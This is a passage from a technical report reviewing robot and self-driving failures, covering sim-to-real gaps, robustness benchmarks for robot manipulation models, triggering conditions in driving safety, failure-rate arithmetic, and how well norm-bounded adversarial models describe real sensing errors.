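Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Sim and Real*, tried to train each part of a policy where it is easiest to learn. They trained the control part in simulation, giving it the exact positions of objects and varying masses, friction and delays so that it would tolerate errors in the simulated physics. They then froze it and used a few real demonstrations to train a second network to turn camera images into the frozen part's inputs.

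With 10 demonstrations per task, the robot stacked a cube in 73% of trials, opened a drawer in 43% and closed a door in 88%. The strongest comparison method, which learned perception and control together from the same demonstrations, succeeded in 20%, 2% and 50%.

The control part never learned from real data, but it was good enough for most cube and door trials. Dynamics errors that the second network couldn't correct therefore caused at most 27% of cube trials and 12% of door trials to fail. These limits suggest that perception would have caused most of the loss in a direct transfer for the cube and the door. The limit for the drawer, 57%, is too high to support the same conclusion.

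But the second network may have corrected more than perception errors. It was trained to make the frozen part's actions match those of the person giving the demonstrations. Suppose the real arm always stops 5 millimetres short, so the person aims 5 millimetres past the cube. The perception network can learn to compensate for the arm's error by estimating that the cube is 5 millimetres farther away than it is, so that the arm reaches it.

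The comparison with the other method doesn't settle this either. That method had to learn control from 10 demonstrations, so its poor results mainly show how useful simulated practice is.

The reverse experiment would keep perception trained on simulated images and adapt only the control part on the real robot. None of the study's three comparison methods does this. If success stayed near zero, perception would account for most of the loss. If success also rose to about 70%, adapting either part alone would be enough, and blaming one gap would be misleading. The experiment would also need a run with neither part adapted, to show how much performance there was to recover.

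### Corrections that help at different stages

The sim-to-real gap that hurts a robot most can differ between searching and grasping. In *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm and a wrist camera to find a cube, pick it up, find a basket and drop the cube in. The full method succeeded in 78% of 60 real-world trials.

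Without random changes to the arm's commands, its mounting and the objects' positions, success fell to 43%. Almost all of that loss occurred before or during the grasp, which the robot completed in 53% of trials instead of 97%. Without random background objects and shifts in the image, success fell to 57%. The robot still grasped the cube in 88% of trials, but it often mistook something in the background for its target and reached the basket in only 63%.

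The dynamics gap was not necessarily larger, because results varied so widely between the three training runs of each version that the order of 43% and 57% could be due to chance. Removing the random changes to the arm and objects also lowered success in simulation, so those changes helped partly by improving training in general. In simulation the robot had learned to stop at nearly the same distance from every cube and then repeat one grasping movement, which failed when the real robot stopped a little farther away. This failure is closer to the table-height problem than to wrong friction. Removing the visual variation raised success in simulation but lowered it in reality, as one would expect if the variation had been correcting for a sim-to-real gap.

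In *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025), a robot plans with a model that predicts the result of each skill, such as pushing or placing. After a failure, the team generated 20 similar simulated examples and trained the model on them. Success at organising a simulated table rose from 11% to 86%, whereas 2,000 extra general examples raised it only to 16%. The test took place in simulation, so the failures came from missing experience rather than a perception or dynamics gap. On the real robot, performance fell when the team added random noise to the measured 3D points, but they didn't run a matching test with wrong friction or mass.

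### Is the gap mainly visual or mainly physical?

Arguments that the gap is mainly visual usually start from the claim that engineers have the physics under control. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* states that system identification has "effectively mitigated" the physical gap, and *RoboRender* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim. The most striking evidence comes from *GS-Playground* (2026), whose simulator builds a scene from images of the real one. A policy trained there picked up a real cube in 18 of 20 trials, while policies with the same network and task setup, trained in three other simulators, never succeeded.

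This shows that a poor visual match can be enough to ruin a policy. It doesn't show that physics was unimportant, because picking up a cube doesn't require a very accurate physics model, and the simulators may have differed in their physics as well as their visuals. The successful policy was also trained on a copy of the test scene.

*TwinAligner* (2025) supports the opposite view. Once its simulator has reproduced the real scene's appearance and the camera's viewpoint, the only remaining differences it lists are friction, mass, centre of mass and the robot's controller. But only physics remains because it fixed the images first, and researchers who start with the physics are left with differences in the images. Aljalbout and colleagues list both photorealistic rendering and contact among the unsolved problems.

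System identification also works much better for some parts of the physics than others. SIMPLER fitted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints, which determine how the arm moves through free space, but took the friction of objects from typical values for their materials. The claim that the physical gap is mostly closed is therefore more convincing for reaching than for gripping.

The answer also depends on how much error a task tolerates. Suppose the camera places a bottle 5 millimetres too far to the left and the arm stops another 5 millimetres too far to the left, so the gripper ends up 10 millimetres off:

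- If the task tolerates 12 millimetres, the grasp succeeds and neither gap matters.
- If it tolerates 7.5 millimetres, fixing either error is enough.
- If it tolerates 4 millimetres, the robot needs both repairs.

The visual and physical errors are the same size in every case, so it is wrong to call the gap "mainly visual" or "mainly physical". To detect interactions between the two, researchers would need to train policies on all four combinations of good or bad rendering and good or bad physics. Jin and colleagues changed one at a time from the same starting point, so their results can't show what happens when both are bad.

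The physics gap matters more when a robot touches objects, because a camera often can't show the problem until it's too late. A policy can use camera images to move a hand that is too far to the left, but a bottle's slipperiness isn't visible until the bottle starts to slide, and by then the fingers may block the camera's view.

The sim-to-real gap that matters most can depend on the sensor, even for the same task. *RoboRender* notes that depth images, 3D points or object positions avoid the mismatch between simulated and real colour images, but they can lose useful information about appearance and may need extra perception software. A robot that switches from colour to depth is no longer affected by unfamiliar wallpaper, but it may fail on a clear bottle. If motion capture supplies the bottle's position instead, nearly all the remaining gap is in the arm and the grip. Similarly, the OpenAI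 hand described earlier depended more on training with sensor noise when it used cameras than when it used motion capture.

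## How much do changes in the environment account for?

Environment changes account for at most 8% of events in the California disengagement reports from 2022 and 2023. That is probably an underestimate, because analysts gave each event only one category, and a single failure can involve both an environment change and a failed component. For example, rain can hide a stopped car from an autonomous vehicle's camera or make the road too slippery for the vehicle to stop.

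### One label for the condition, another for the component

Car-safety engineers already distinguish conditions in the environment from the system weaknesses they expose. Their term SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that a "triggering condition" is an external factor, such as weather, glare or an unusual road user, that sets off a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency lies in the part of the system that senses, plans or acts. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the examples of a radar with too short a range and a steering system with limited capabilities.

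Analysts could label failures in the same way, recording both the triggering condition and the first component that fell short. The table shows both labels for three conditions, each of which can cause more than one kind of failure.

| Triggering condition | What happens | Component that failed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens hide a stopped car until it is too late to brake | Perception | Perception failure |
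| Heavy rain | The car detects the stopped car in time but slides into it | Control | Dynamics failure |
| Roadworks | The car trusts its old map and places itself in a lane that no longer exists | Localization | Perception failure |
| Roadworks | The car detects the new lane, but its planner refuses to cross the old line and stops in traffic | Planning | Decision failure |
| Unfamiliar clear bottle | The robot's depth camera misses the near side, so the gripper closes in the wrong place | Perception | Perception failure |
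| Unfamiliar clear bottle | The gripper closes in the right place, but the thin wall gives way and the bottle slips | Control | Dynamics failure |

If each failure had one label for its trigger and another for the component that failed, rain could, for example, be the trigger in 15% of failures and perception the failed component in 40%, and some failures could be in both groups. Using two labels also makes some awkward cases easier to classify. When a methane sensor dragged the underwater vehicle Sentry to one side and the controller didn't compensate, the sensor would be the trigger and the controller the failed component.

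Cars can fail in the rain for reasons unrelated to rain, so a condition that was present during a failure didn't necessarily trigger it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes simulating a scenario with and without the condition, and calling it a trigger only if the system performs worse with it. Engineers also look for the level at which the condition starts to affect performance. Crash investigators usually can't repeat the event, so they would often have to record the trigger as "unknown".

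Not every trigger is an environment change. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) mentions direct sunlight that blinds a camera. Low sun can do this on any clear evening, but it is an environment change only if the designers didn't account for it or it was missing from the training data.

### Early experiments: Factor World and The Colosseum

Robotics researchers can test directly what triggers failures by changing one factor in a scene at a time, such as the lighting. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, using a real mobile robot that had learned to pick up objects from more than 115,000 human demonstrations. It succeeded in 92% of trials in familiar conditions, 89% with a new background, 83% with new lighting and 81% with new irrelevant objects. A new table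 texture reduced success to 53% and a new camera angle to 46%.

The comparison of background and table is unusually well controlled because the team covered both with the same patterned paper. The camera result probably reflects the training data more than any general effect of cameras, since every demonstration used the same head angle. In Factor World, the team's simulated benchmark, the largest loss from any one factor fell from about 40 percentage points to less than 10 when the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

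Changing two factors together usually did little extra harm. On the real robot, a new table texture with new irrelevant objects gave 50%, compared with 53% for the texture alone. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of factors gave results within 6% of the result for the more harmful factor alone.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects from combined changes than Factor World did. It tested five systems on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 environmental factors. Changing a single factor typically cut success by 30% to 50%, and changing all of them together cut it by at least 75%. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because changing every factor at once is a much harsher test than changing two, as Factor World did.

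The two studies differ on which factor hurts most. In The Colosseum's real-robot tests, changing the object's colour cut success by 83%, while changing its size did no harm. Two of the simulated systems tolerated camera movements well because they used depth readings to rebuild the scene in three dimensions before choosing an action. A robot's weak points therefore depend on how it represents the scene as well as on what varied in its training.

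### Camera position and starting pose

Most later studies test vision-language-action models, often on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors one at a time for ten such models. The table shows their average results beside results from two real robots. The last column comes from *RoboSnap* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which trained the model π0.5 on 30 real demonstrations for each of ten tasks and tested it 30 times per task in each condition.

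| Factor changed | Factor World team's real robot | LIBERO-Plus, simulated | RoboSnap, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 91% | 33% |
| Background | 89% | 68% (including table texture) | Not tested |
| Lighting | 83% | 61% | 26% |
| Irrelevant or background objects | 81% | Included in layout | 29% |
| Table texture | 53% | Included in background | 26% |
| Object position or layout | Not tested | 61% | 17% |
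| Instruction | Not tested | 65% | Not tested |
| Image noise | Not tested | 51% | Not tested |
| Camera position | 46% | 28% | 13% |
| Robot's starting pose | Not tested | 31% | 6% |

In every study that tested them, changes to the robot's starting pose and the camera's position lowered success the most. In RoboSnap, a new starting pose cut the robot's successes by 83% and a new camera position cut them by 59%, compared with 20% for new lighting. Adding simulated demonstrations to the training data raised the success rate with a new starting pose from 6% to 23%. It also raised the success rate in the original scene from 33% to 42%, so part of the gain came from a better policy overall.

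Newer models do better on the LIBERO-Plus tests but mostly have the same weak points. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models averaged 58% with a changed camera and 60% with a changed robot. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 95% with new lighting but 66% with a new camera position and 61% with a new starting pose.

Learned policies are not always sensitive to the starting pose. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the model succeeded in 96% of runs with a new starting pose, but in only 61% with a new camera position and 58% with a new layout.

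These factors have no common scale, so the rankings also depend on how much the researchers changed each one. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that the comparison doesn't establish causes.

The effect of a camera change also depends on which cameras the policy uses. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% success when the camera changed, but a version without the wrist camera kept only 17%. Part of that advantage comes from the test, which moved only the external camera. In the simulations in *RoboLab* (2026), which moved both cameras, success depended heavily on keeping the wrist camera near its usual position, and the policies tolerated changes to the external camera much better.

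### Further evidence from real robots

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests the effect of changing only the camera position on a real robot. A policy trained with several camera placements succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from familiar placements and 48 of 90 from new ones. The drop depended heavily on the task. With new placements, successes at taking headphones off a stand fell from 25 in 30 trials to 5 in 30, but the robot still closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30. With a training method designed to make actions agree across views, the policy succeeded in 67 of 90 trials from new placements.

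Broad training can make some changes almost harmless. In its developers' own tests, the model in *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) picked and placed objects successfully in 96.25% of attempts under normal lighting and 96.04% under changed lighting, a difference of one attempt out of the 480 made in each setting. Success was 94% in unfamiliar scenes and 88% with unfamiliar objects. These objects belonged to familiar categories, such as another brand of drink, so stranger objects might well cause more failures.

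Simulation seems to predict relative drops in success better than absolute success rates. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) repeated five of their simulated tasks on a real arm under seven conditions. After they divided each success rate by the rate in the unchanged scene, simulation and reality differed by 12 percentage points on average. They checked only one policy and didn't test the camera or starting positions on the real arm.

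### Why a small loss doesn't always mean robustness

A policy can appear to handle a change because it ignores the thing that changed. Rewording the instruction hurt the LIBERO-Plus models relatively little. But when Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to fetch the original object.

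*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour with objects. Three models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks failed almost completely when the team moved the objects. OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 kept 38% on one group of tasks. When the team removed the target object, the robot still reached for the object's usual place and closed the gripper on air.

These failures are easy to label by condition, because the researchers chose the condition, but much harder to label by component. Reaching for the old position looks like a perception failure, but the model may have registered the change and repeated a memorised movement anyway, which would be a decision failure. Models failed almost completely when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, so they do use the images, though perhaps mainly to recognise the scene rather than to locate the object. Without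 a separate position estimate to inspect, researchers can't tell from these experiments which component failed.

### Changes that a camera can't see

Most of the factors above alter the image, so the experiments are likely to make environment changes look like perception problems. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale et al., 2025) separates visible changes from hidden ones, such as changes to an object's mass or friction. Only two of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy studies it compares varied hidden properties of objects. The paper's own test of open-source models, with 885 real trials, didn't vary them.

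The Colosseum was one of the two, but its friction test was mild. The coefficient ranged from 0.75 to 1.0, so by the earlier grip formula the most slippery object needed only a third more force than the least slippery. Most of the systems also couldn't do the relevant tasks in the first place, so their results were inconclusive. LIBERO has a related limitation, because its movable objects are far lighter than the real ones. Their median weight is 23 grams, according to *RoboAda* (2026), so a policy tested there rarely has to hold anything heavy.

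Hidden changes can cause losses just as large. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) reports that a bias in the motors or an offset in the joint sensors cut a policy's performance from nearly perfect to close to zero. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes simulated tests of eight factors. A different gripper and a rotated frame of reference at the robot's base caused the largest losses, and changes to the camera, lighting, table and objects mattered less. Changes to the motors, sensors, gripper and base are changes to the robot rather than its surroundings, but a company that installs the same policy in a new factory may well face both kinds at once.

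### Rain, snow, fog and glare

Weather can affect both perception and dynamics. Fog and glare mainly reduce what a car can detect, black ice mainly reduces its grip, and rain and snow do both. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) includes a hazard analysis of an automated vehicle, which identifies one condition that could make the vehicle brake for an object that isn't there and another that could reduce the road's friction so much that the vehicle can't stop before hitting an obstacle.

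None of the driving records discussed so far gives a failure rate for any of these conditions. The study of human drivers counted crashes on slippery roads, but it does not cover how snow or glare affects a robotaxi's sensors.

A calculation shows how the two effects combine. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a friction coefficient μ, needs a distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2μg)

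to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour with a delay of 0.3 seconds. On the dry road in Tempe, where police estimated braking at 0.92 g, it would need about 15 metres. On packed snow with a μ of 0.2, it would need about 53 metres.

Now suppose the car can detect a stopped vehicle 60 metres away in clear air but only 40 metres away in falling snow. The car would stop in time if snow reduced only its detection range or only the road's grip, but it crashes when snow reduces both. Tyres that raised μ to 0.3 would prevent the crash by cutting the stopping distance to 37 metres. Slowing to 40 kilometres an hour would also prevent it, by cutting the distance to 35 metres.

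The condition label is snow, but the component label depends on the car's estimates of its detection range and the road's grip. If both estimates were good, the first decisive error was the planner's choice of speed, so this is a decision failure. If the car overestimated the grip, this is a dynamics failure. An analyst who considered only the late detection would probably call it a perception failure.

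### From a share of failures to a rate per mile

A dangerous condition can account for few failures simply because vehicles rarely meet it. To find out how dangerous it is, an analyst also needs its exposure, meaning the share of miles driven in that condition:

failure rate in the condition = overall failure rate × (share of failures ÷ share of miles)

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and has 200 failures, or 0.2 per thousand miles. Eight of the failures (4%) happen in snow, where the fleet drives only 5,000 miles (0.5% of the total). Its failure rate in snow is therefore 0.2 × (4 ÷ 0.5) = 1.6 per thousand miles. In all other conditions it has 192 failures in 995,000 miles, or about 0.19 per thousand. The fleet therefore fails about eight times as often per mile in snow, even though few of its failures happen there.

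At the ordinary rate, about one failure would have happened in those 5,000 miles. Snow therefore probably explains about seven of the eight failures, though we can't tell which seven. This estimate assumes the snowy miles were otherwise similar to the rest. If the company sent its cars only onto quiet roads when it snowed, the true effect of snow is larger.

If the company expands to a colder city and drives 10% of its miles in snow, with the same two failure rates, it will have about 334 failures per million miles, 160 of them in snow. The share of failures that happen in snow rises from 4% to 48%, although the cars are no worse at driving in snow than before.

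Failure rates in rare conditions are also uncertain because there are few failures to count. With eight failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in snow runs from about 0.7 to 3.2 per thousand miles. If the fleet had driven the 5,000 miles without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per thousand, three times the overall average.

The calculation works only when failures are labeled by condition. A company can log how many miles its cars drive in snow, but perception is in use on every mile, so there is no smaller number of miles to divide perception failures by. An analyst who records only which component failed can't later work out which conditions were dangerous.

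The robot experiments measure how much a condition lowers the success rate, but not how often robots meet that condition. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 37 percentage points, and changing the lighting lowered it by 11. Suppose that in a real workshop someone knocks the camera out of place in 1% of runs, while the lighting differs from the training data in half of them. If the success rate fell by the same amounts there, the camera would cause about 0.4 extra failures per hundred runs and the lighting about 6. The workshop would do better to fix the lighting first, even though moving the camera lowers the success rate by more than three times as much.

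## Do real sensing errors fit inside a norm-bounded perturbation?

A certificate covers a real sensing error only if the error stays within the ε that the certificate assumes. A joint sensor's rounding error usually does, a two-metre position error rarely does, and the omission of a bus from the list of detected objects does not. Whether an error fits also depends on where in the system one measures it, because a detector can miss a bus in an unaltered image.

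### The state-adversarial model

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary its usual mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each true state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report in its place. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value Ṽ(s), meaning the expected discounted reward from s onward under the most harmful adversary, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

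Only the choice of action depends on the false state ŝ.

If B(s) is too large, observations become worthless. A toy example in the paper shows this with three states and two actions. The best ordinary policy takes the second action in state 1 and the first action in states 2 and 3, which earns a total of 100. An adversary that can report any state as any other reports state 1 as state 2, and both other states as state 1. The policy then always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random earns 50 with or without the adversary.

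In theory, B(s) can be any set, but Zhang and colleagues use a norm bound in their experiments, which makes B(s) a ball of radius ε around s. Most later work also uses this ball, and so considers a narrower class of adversaries than the model allows.

### How large is ε in practice?

Zhang and colleagues used these values, all with the maximum norm. The simulated robots' states are normalised, so ε has no physical unit.

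| Task | Observation | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | Pixels scaled from 0 to 1 | 1/255 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Normalised state | 0.05 |
| Hopper (one leg) and Humanoid | Normalised state | 0.075 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Normalised state | 0.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | Normalised state | 0.3 |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | Normalised state | 1.5 |

Normalisation commonly divides each reading by its standard deviation. In that case, an ε of 0.075 allows an error of about 1.3 degrees in a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians. It allows an error of 1.5 metres in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, if that distance has a standard deviation of 20 metres.

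Even within the tiny pixel bound, a change of one brightness step per pixel took an ordinary policy for the game Pong from the best possible score, 21, to the worst, −21. Zhang and colleagues' training method let them certify every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They considered a certificate for the total reward impossible for most tasks, but later work obtained such certificates through policy smoothing.

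The model has changed little since. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses a maximum-norm ball around the true state and notes that most related research does too. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) works within the state-adversarial model and bounds the "robustness gap", the difference between a policy's normal value and its value under the strongest adversary. *CAMP in the Odyssey* uses the Euclidean norm instead. Its certificates for CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, use smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0. Its budgets for Atari games are again in units of 1/255. In 2026, Li and colleagues extended certificates from expected reward to expected utility, which can give more weight to bad runs, but still bounded the perturbations by a norm.

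Researchers now choose ε by convention. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses the "commonly adopted values" for each simulated robot. Shared values make papers comparable, but someone who wants to use a certificate on a real robot still has to measure that robot's sensing errors.

### A clean image can give a wrong output

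Suppose a camera takes a sharp picture of a bus, but the detector misses it. Under a bound on pixels, the perturbation is zero because the image is exactly what the camera should have recorded. The failure therefore fits within every ε, but an action certificate doesn't help. It guarantees the same action on nearby images even if that action is wrong, and a larger certified radius only extends that guarantee to more images.

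A certificate for total reward is somewhat better, because it includes the reward lost when the policy misses a bus in the runs used to calculate the bound. But if those runs come from a simulator in which the detector never misses a bus, the bound leaves out that loss.

If the adversary instead acts after the perception software, the observation is the software's estimate of the state, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. The missed bus then counts as an observation error. To cover that error, the bound has to allow the whole bus to disappear from the estimate.

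| | Bound on pixels | Bound on the state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct observation | The unaltered image | The true positions and speeds |
| Detector misses a bus in an unaltered image | Perturbation of zero | Loss of a whole entry |
| Detector places the bus 2 metres too far away | Perturbation of zero | Perturbation of 2 metres |
| What ε would have to describe | Noise in the camera | Errors of the camera and the perception software together |

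A small bound on pixel changes doesn't imply a small bound on the error in the state estimate, because detectors usually discard objects below some confidence score. If the threshold is 0.2, a change in brightness that lowers a bus's score from 0.21 to 0.19 removes the bus from the detector's output. Someone would have to prove separately that no permitted change to the image can do this, and the proof still wouldn't cover buses that scored below 0.2 before the change.

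Zhang and colleagues use both kinds of bound. Their Atari experiments perturb the screen, while their example of a car with a GPS error perturbs the estimated position. The Atari screen shows nearly everything that matters and is always drawn correctly, but a camera on a road may miss important things or record them incorrectly. The second kind of bound is therefore closer to the failures in crash reports and vehicle logs, and the comparison below uses that bound except where it mentions pixels.

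| Property | Norm-bounded adversary | Errors of real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most ε at every step | Mostly small, occasionally several metres |
| Persistence | Any sequence within ε, including a constant bias | Drift and missed objects can last for many steps |
| Discreteness | Shifts numbers by a limited amount | Objects vanish, appear or change class |
| Dependence on the scene | Usually the same ε everywhere | Depends on distance, occlusion and nearby objects |
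| Intent | Picks the error that hurts this policy most | No intent, though errors can coincide with danger |

### Size

At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds shifts the reported position of a stationary bus by 2 metres, even when every sensor is accurate. This exceeds the 1.5 metres that an ε of 0.075 allowed in the example above.

During one of the Munich rides, the van's estimated position drifted by about 2 metres on a highway. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. If the drift was sideways and the car steered to keep its estimated position in the middle, its side would end up 1.25 metres over the line. Seegert and colleagues don't give the direction of the drift, and a drift along the lane would have been less dangerous.

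Raising ε to 2 metres wouldn't produce a useful certificate. Once ε reaches 0.75 metres, the adversary can make the reading "in the middle" both when the car touches the left line and when it touches the right one, so a policy that relies only on this reading can't tell which way to steer. The car would need another source of information, such as a camera that detects the lane markings, and a certificate would have to model both sources.

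Position errors can be dangerous even if the software detects every object. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) simulated a car running the open-source driving software Apollo, with perception errors based on those Apollo made on recorded data. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the version with only a front camera came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, while the version with lidar never did. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar version, but its position estimates were so poor that the software didn't recognise the coming collision. This result is for one set of camera software, so it doesn't show that cameras are generally this bad.

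### Persistence

The Munich van had 4 failures at 316 traffic lights. Seegert and colleagues explain that a few consecutive misclassified frames are enough to cause a disengagement, and they infer that probably fewer than 1% of frames were misclassified.

Whether errors come in groups matters, as a calculation with assumed numbers shows. Suppose the software examines 100 frames at each light, gets 1% of them wrong independently, and fails after three wrong frames in a row. The chance that any three given frames are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million, and such a run could start at 98 places. The software would then fail at about 1 light in 10,000, or 0.03 times in 316 lights, whereas the van had 4 failures, more than 100 times as many.

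Errors that persist from frame to frame would explain the difference, as when low sun makes a red light look dark for half a second. But independent errors could also explain the result under different assumptions. If two wrong frames in a row were enough to cause a failure, independent errors would cause one at about 1 light in 100, or roughly 3 in 316, which is close to what happened. If it took three, an error rate of 5% per frame would be enough. The traffic-light results therefore suggest that errors persist between frames, but don't prove it.

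The van's other failures are clearer evidence that errors can persist. The 2-metre drift lasted for the rest of the ride, which the team had to end. Seegert and colleagues suspect a fault in the satellite positioning. In eight cases, the software lost an object that was still there, and the loss lasted long enough that the driver took over.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a crash depends on how many frames in a row the detector misses a stopped car. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a collision. If the detector misses the car in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 given frames is 1 in 100 trillion. If the overall rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a quarter of all runs of misses would last at least 14 frames,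 and a run that long would begin about every 400 frames.

The length of the gaps between detections can therefore matter more than the overall detection rate. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle avoided more collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not help further. Even at low rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

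A persistent error can stay within the usual bound, which applies to each step separately. If ε is 0.5 metres, the adversary may report the bus half a metre too far away at every step. The certificates of Li and colleagues instead apply the bound to the whole run. Over 100 steps, a bound that allows one bad reading of 2 metres allows a constant error of only 0.2 metres.

Training against an adversary gives less protection from persistent errors than a certificate does. Liang and colleagues limited how much the perturbation could change from one step to the next, usually to ε/5. At that limit, the adversary needs ten steps to go from the largest error in one direction to the largest in the other. Every such sequence also lies within the ordinary bound, yet a simulated robot that kept its balance under ordinary attacks tended to fall to one side under these slower-changing ones.

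A restricted attack can do more harm in tests because researchers have to search for attacks, and the search doesn't always find the worst one. In principle, an unrestricted adversary is always at least as strong. The restriction directs the search towards steady pushes in one direction, which turn out to be especially harmful. A valid certificate for the full ball would cover these too. Liang and colleagues' restriction is also much more like a slow drift than a lost bus, which disappears between one frame and the next.

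### Discreteness

Piazzoni and colleagues divide perception errors into missed and false detections, wrong classes, errors in measured quantities such as position, and changes in any of these over time. Only errors in measured quantities fit naturally into a distance bound, because they are shifts in a number. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections separately from measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides errors into random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias.

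When a bus 15 metres ahead disappears from the object list, the list gets shorter, and the usual norms can't be used to compare lists of different lengths. An engineer can avoid this problem by giving each possible object a fixed place in the list, with a flag that is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. Losing the bus then changes the flag by 1. The engineer can also record a missing object as an object at the sensor's maximum range, say 100 metres, so that losing the bus counts as an error of 85 metres.

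Neither option gives a useful bound. An ε large enough to change a flag lets the adversary delete every object and add false ones at every step. As in the toy example, the observations then carry no information about whether the road is free, so the only way to guarantee that the car never hits a bus would be to keep it parked.

A more realistic limit would let the adversary delete an object for at most, say, five consecutive frames. The general state-adversarial model could include this rule if the state also recorded how long the object had been missing. But the set of permitted errors would no longer be a ball around the true state, so a certificate for a ball wouldn't cover it.

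### Dependence on the scene

A perception error model takes the true scene as input and returns a plausible list of detected objects that includes errors. For example, *CoPEM* (2022) describes shifting an object's position or removing the object from the list. Because researchers fit these models to the mistakes of real detectors, the models are good evidence about what sensing errors look like.

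Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, and sorted objects into four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated the chances that a detected object stays detected and that a missed one stays missed, along with the distribution of position errors. Objects were generally less likely to be detected when they were farther away or when something blocked the view. A single ε large enough for a half-hidden car 60 metres away would be far too large for a car in plain view at 10 metres.

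Models that treat objects one at a time still miss some error patterns, such as duplicate detections of one car or similar errors across a row of parked cars. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) can reproduce these patterns with a neural network that considers all the objects and the map together. The paper fits this network to three camera-based detectors on nuScenes and compares it with simpler models. The table shows how far each model's error statistics differed from those of the detector DETR3D, with lower numbers meaning a closer match.

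| Error model | Precision | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same random errors in every scene | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.601 |
| Best result of any model that treats objects separately | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR without false detections | 0.051 | 0.115 | 0.182 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.133 |

The model with the same random errors everywhere is most like a fixed ε, and its mismatch in position was nine times EMPERROR's. That model also randomly missed objects at the detector's average rate, so its poor match isn't simply due to leaving out misses. For errors in an object's orientation, EMPERROR was no better than the best simple model.

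Neither the table nor the method shows how long errors last. Researchers need models that estimate each error from the previous one to show this. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one such model, which reproduces long-lasting correlations in sensor errors. It was trained on data from drives on European highways and trunk roads.

### Intent

Unlike a sensor, the adversary picks the error that does the most damage to a particular policy. The table shows how much this matters, using Zhang and colleagues' average rewards for ordinary policies with exact observations, with random observation errors within ε, and under the strongest attack they found.

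| Task | ε | Exact observations | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors reduced the Hopper policy's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 77%. For Humanoid, the reward was slightly higher with random errors, presumably by chance. A certificate that covers the worst case can therefore be far too pessimistic about ordinary noise of the same size.

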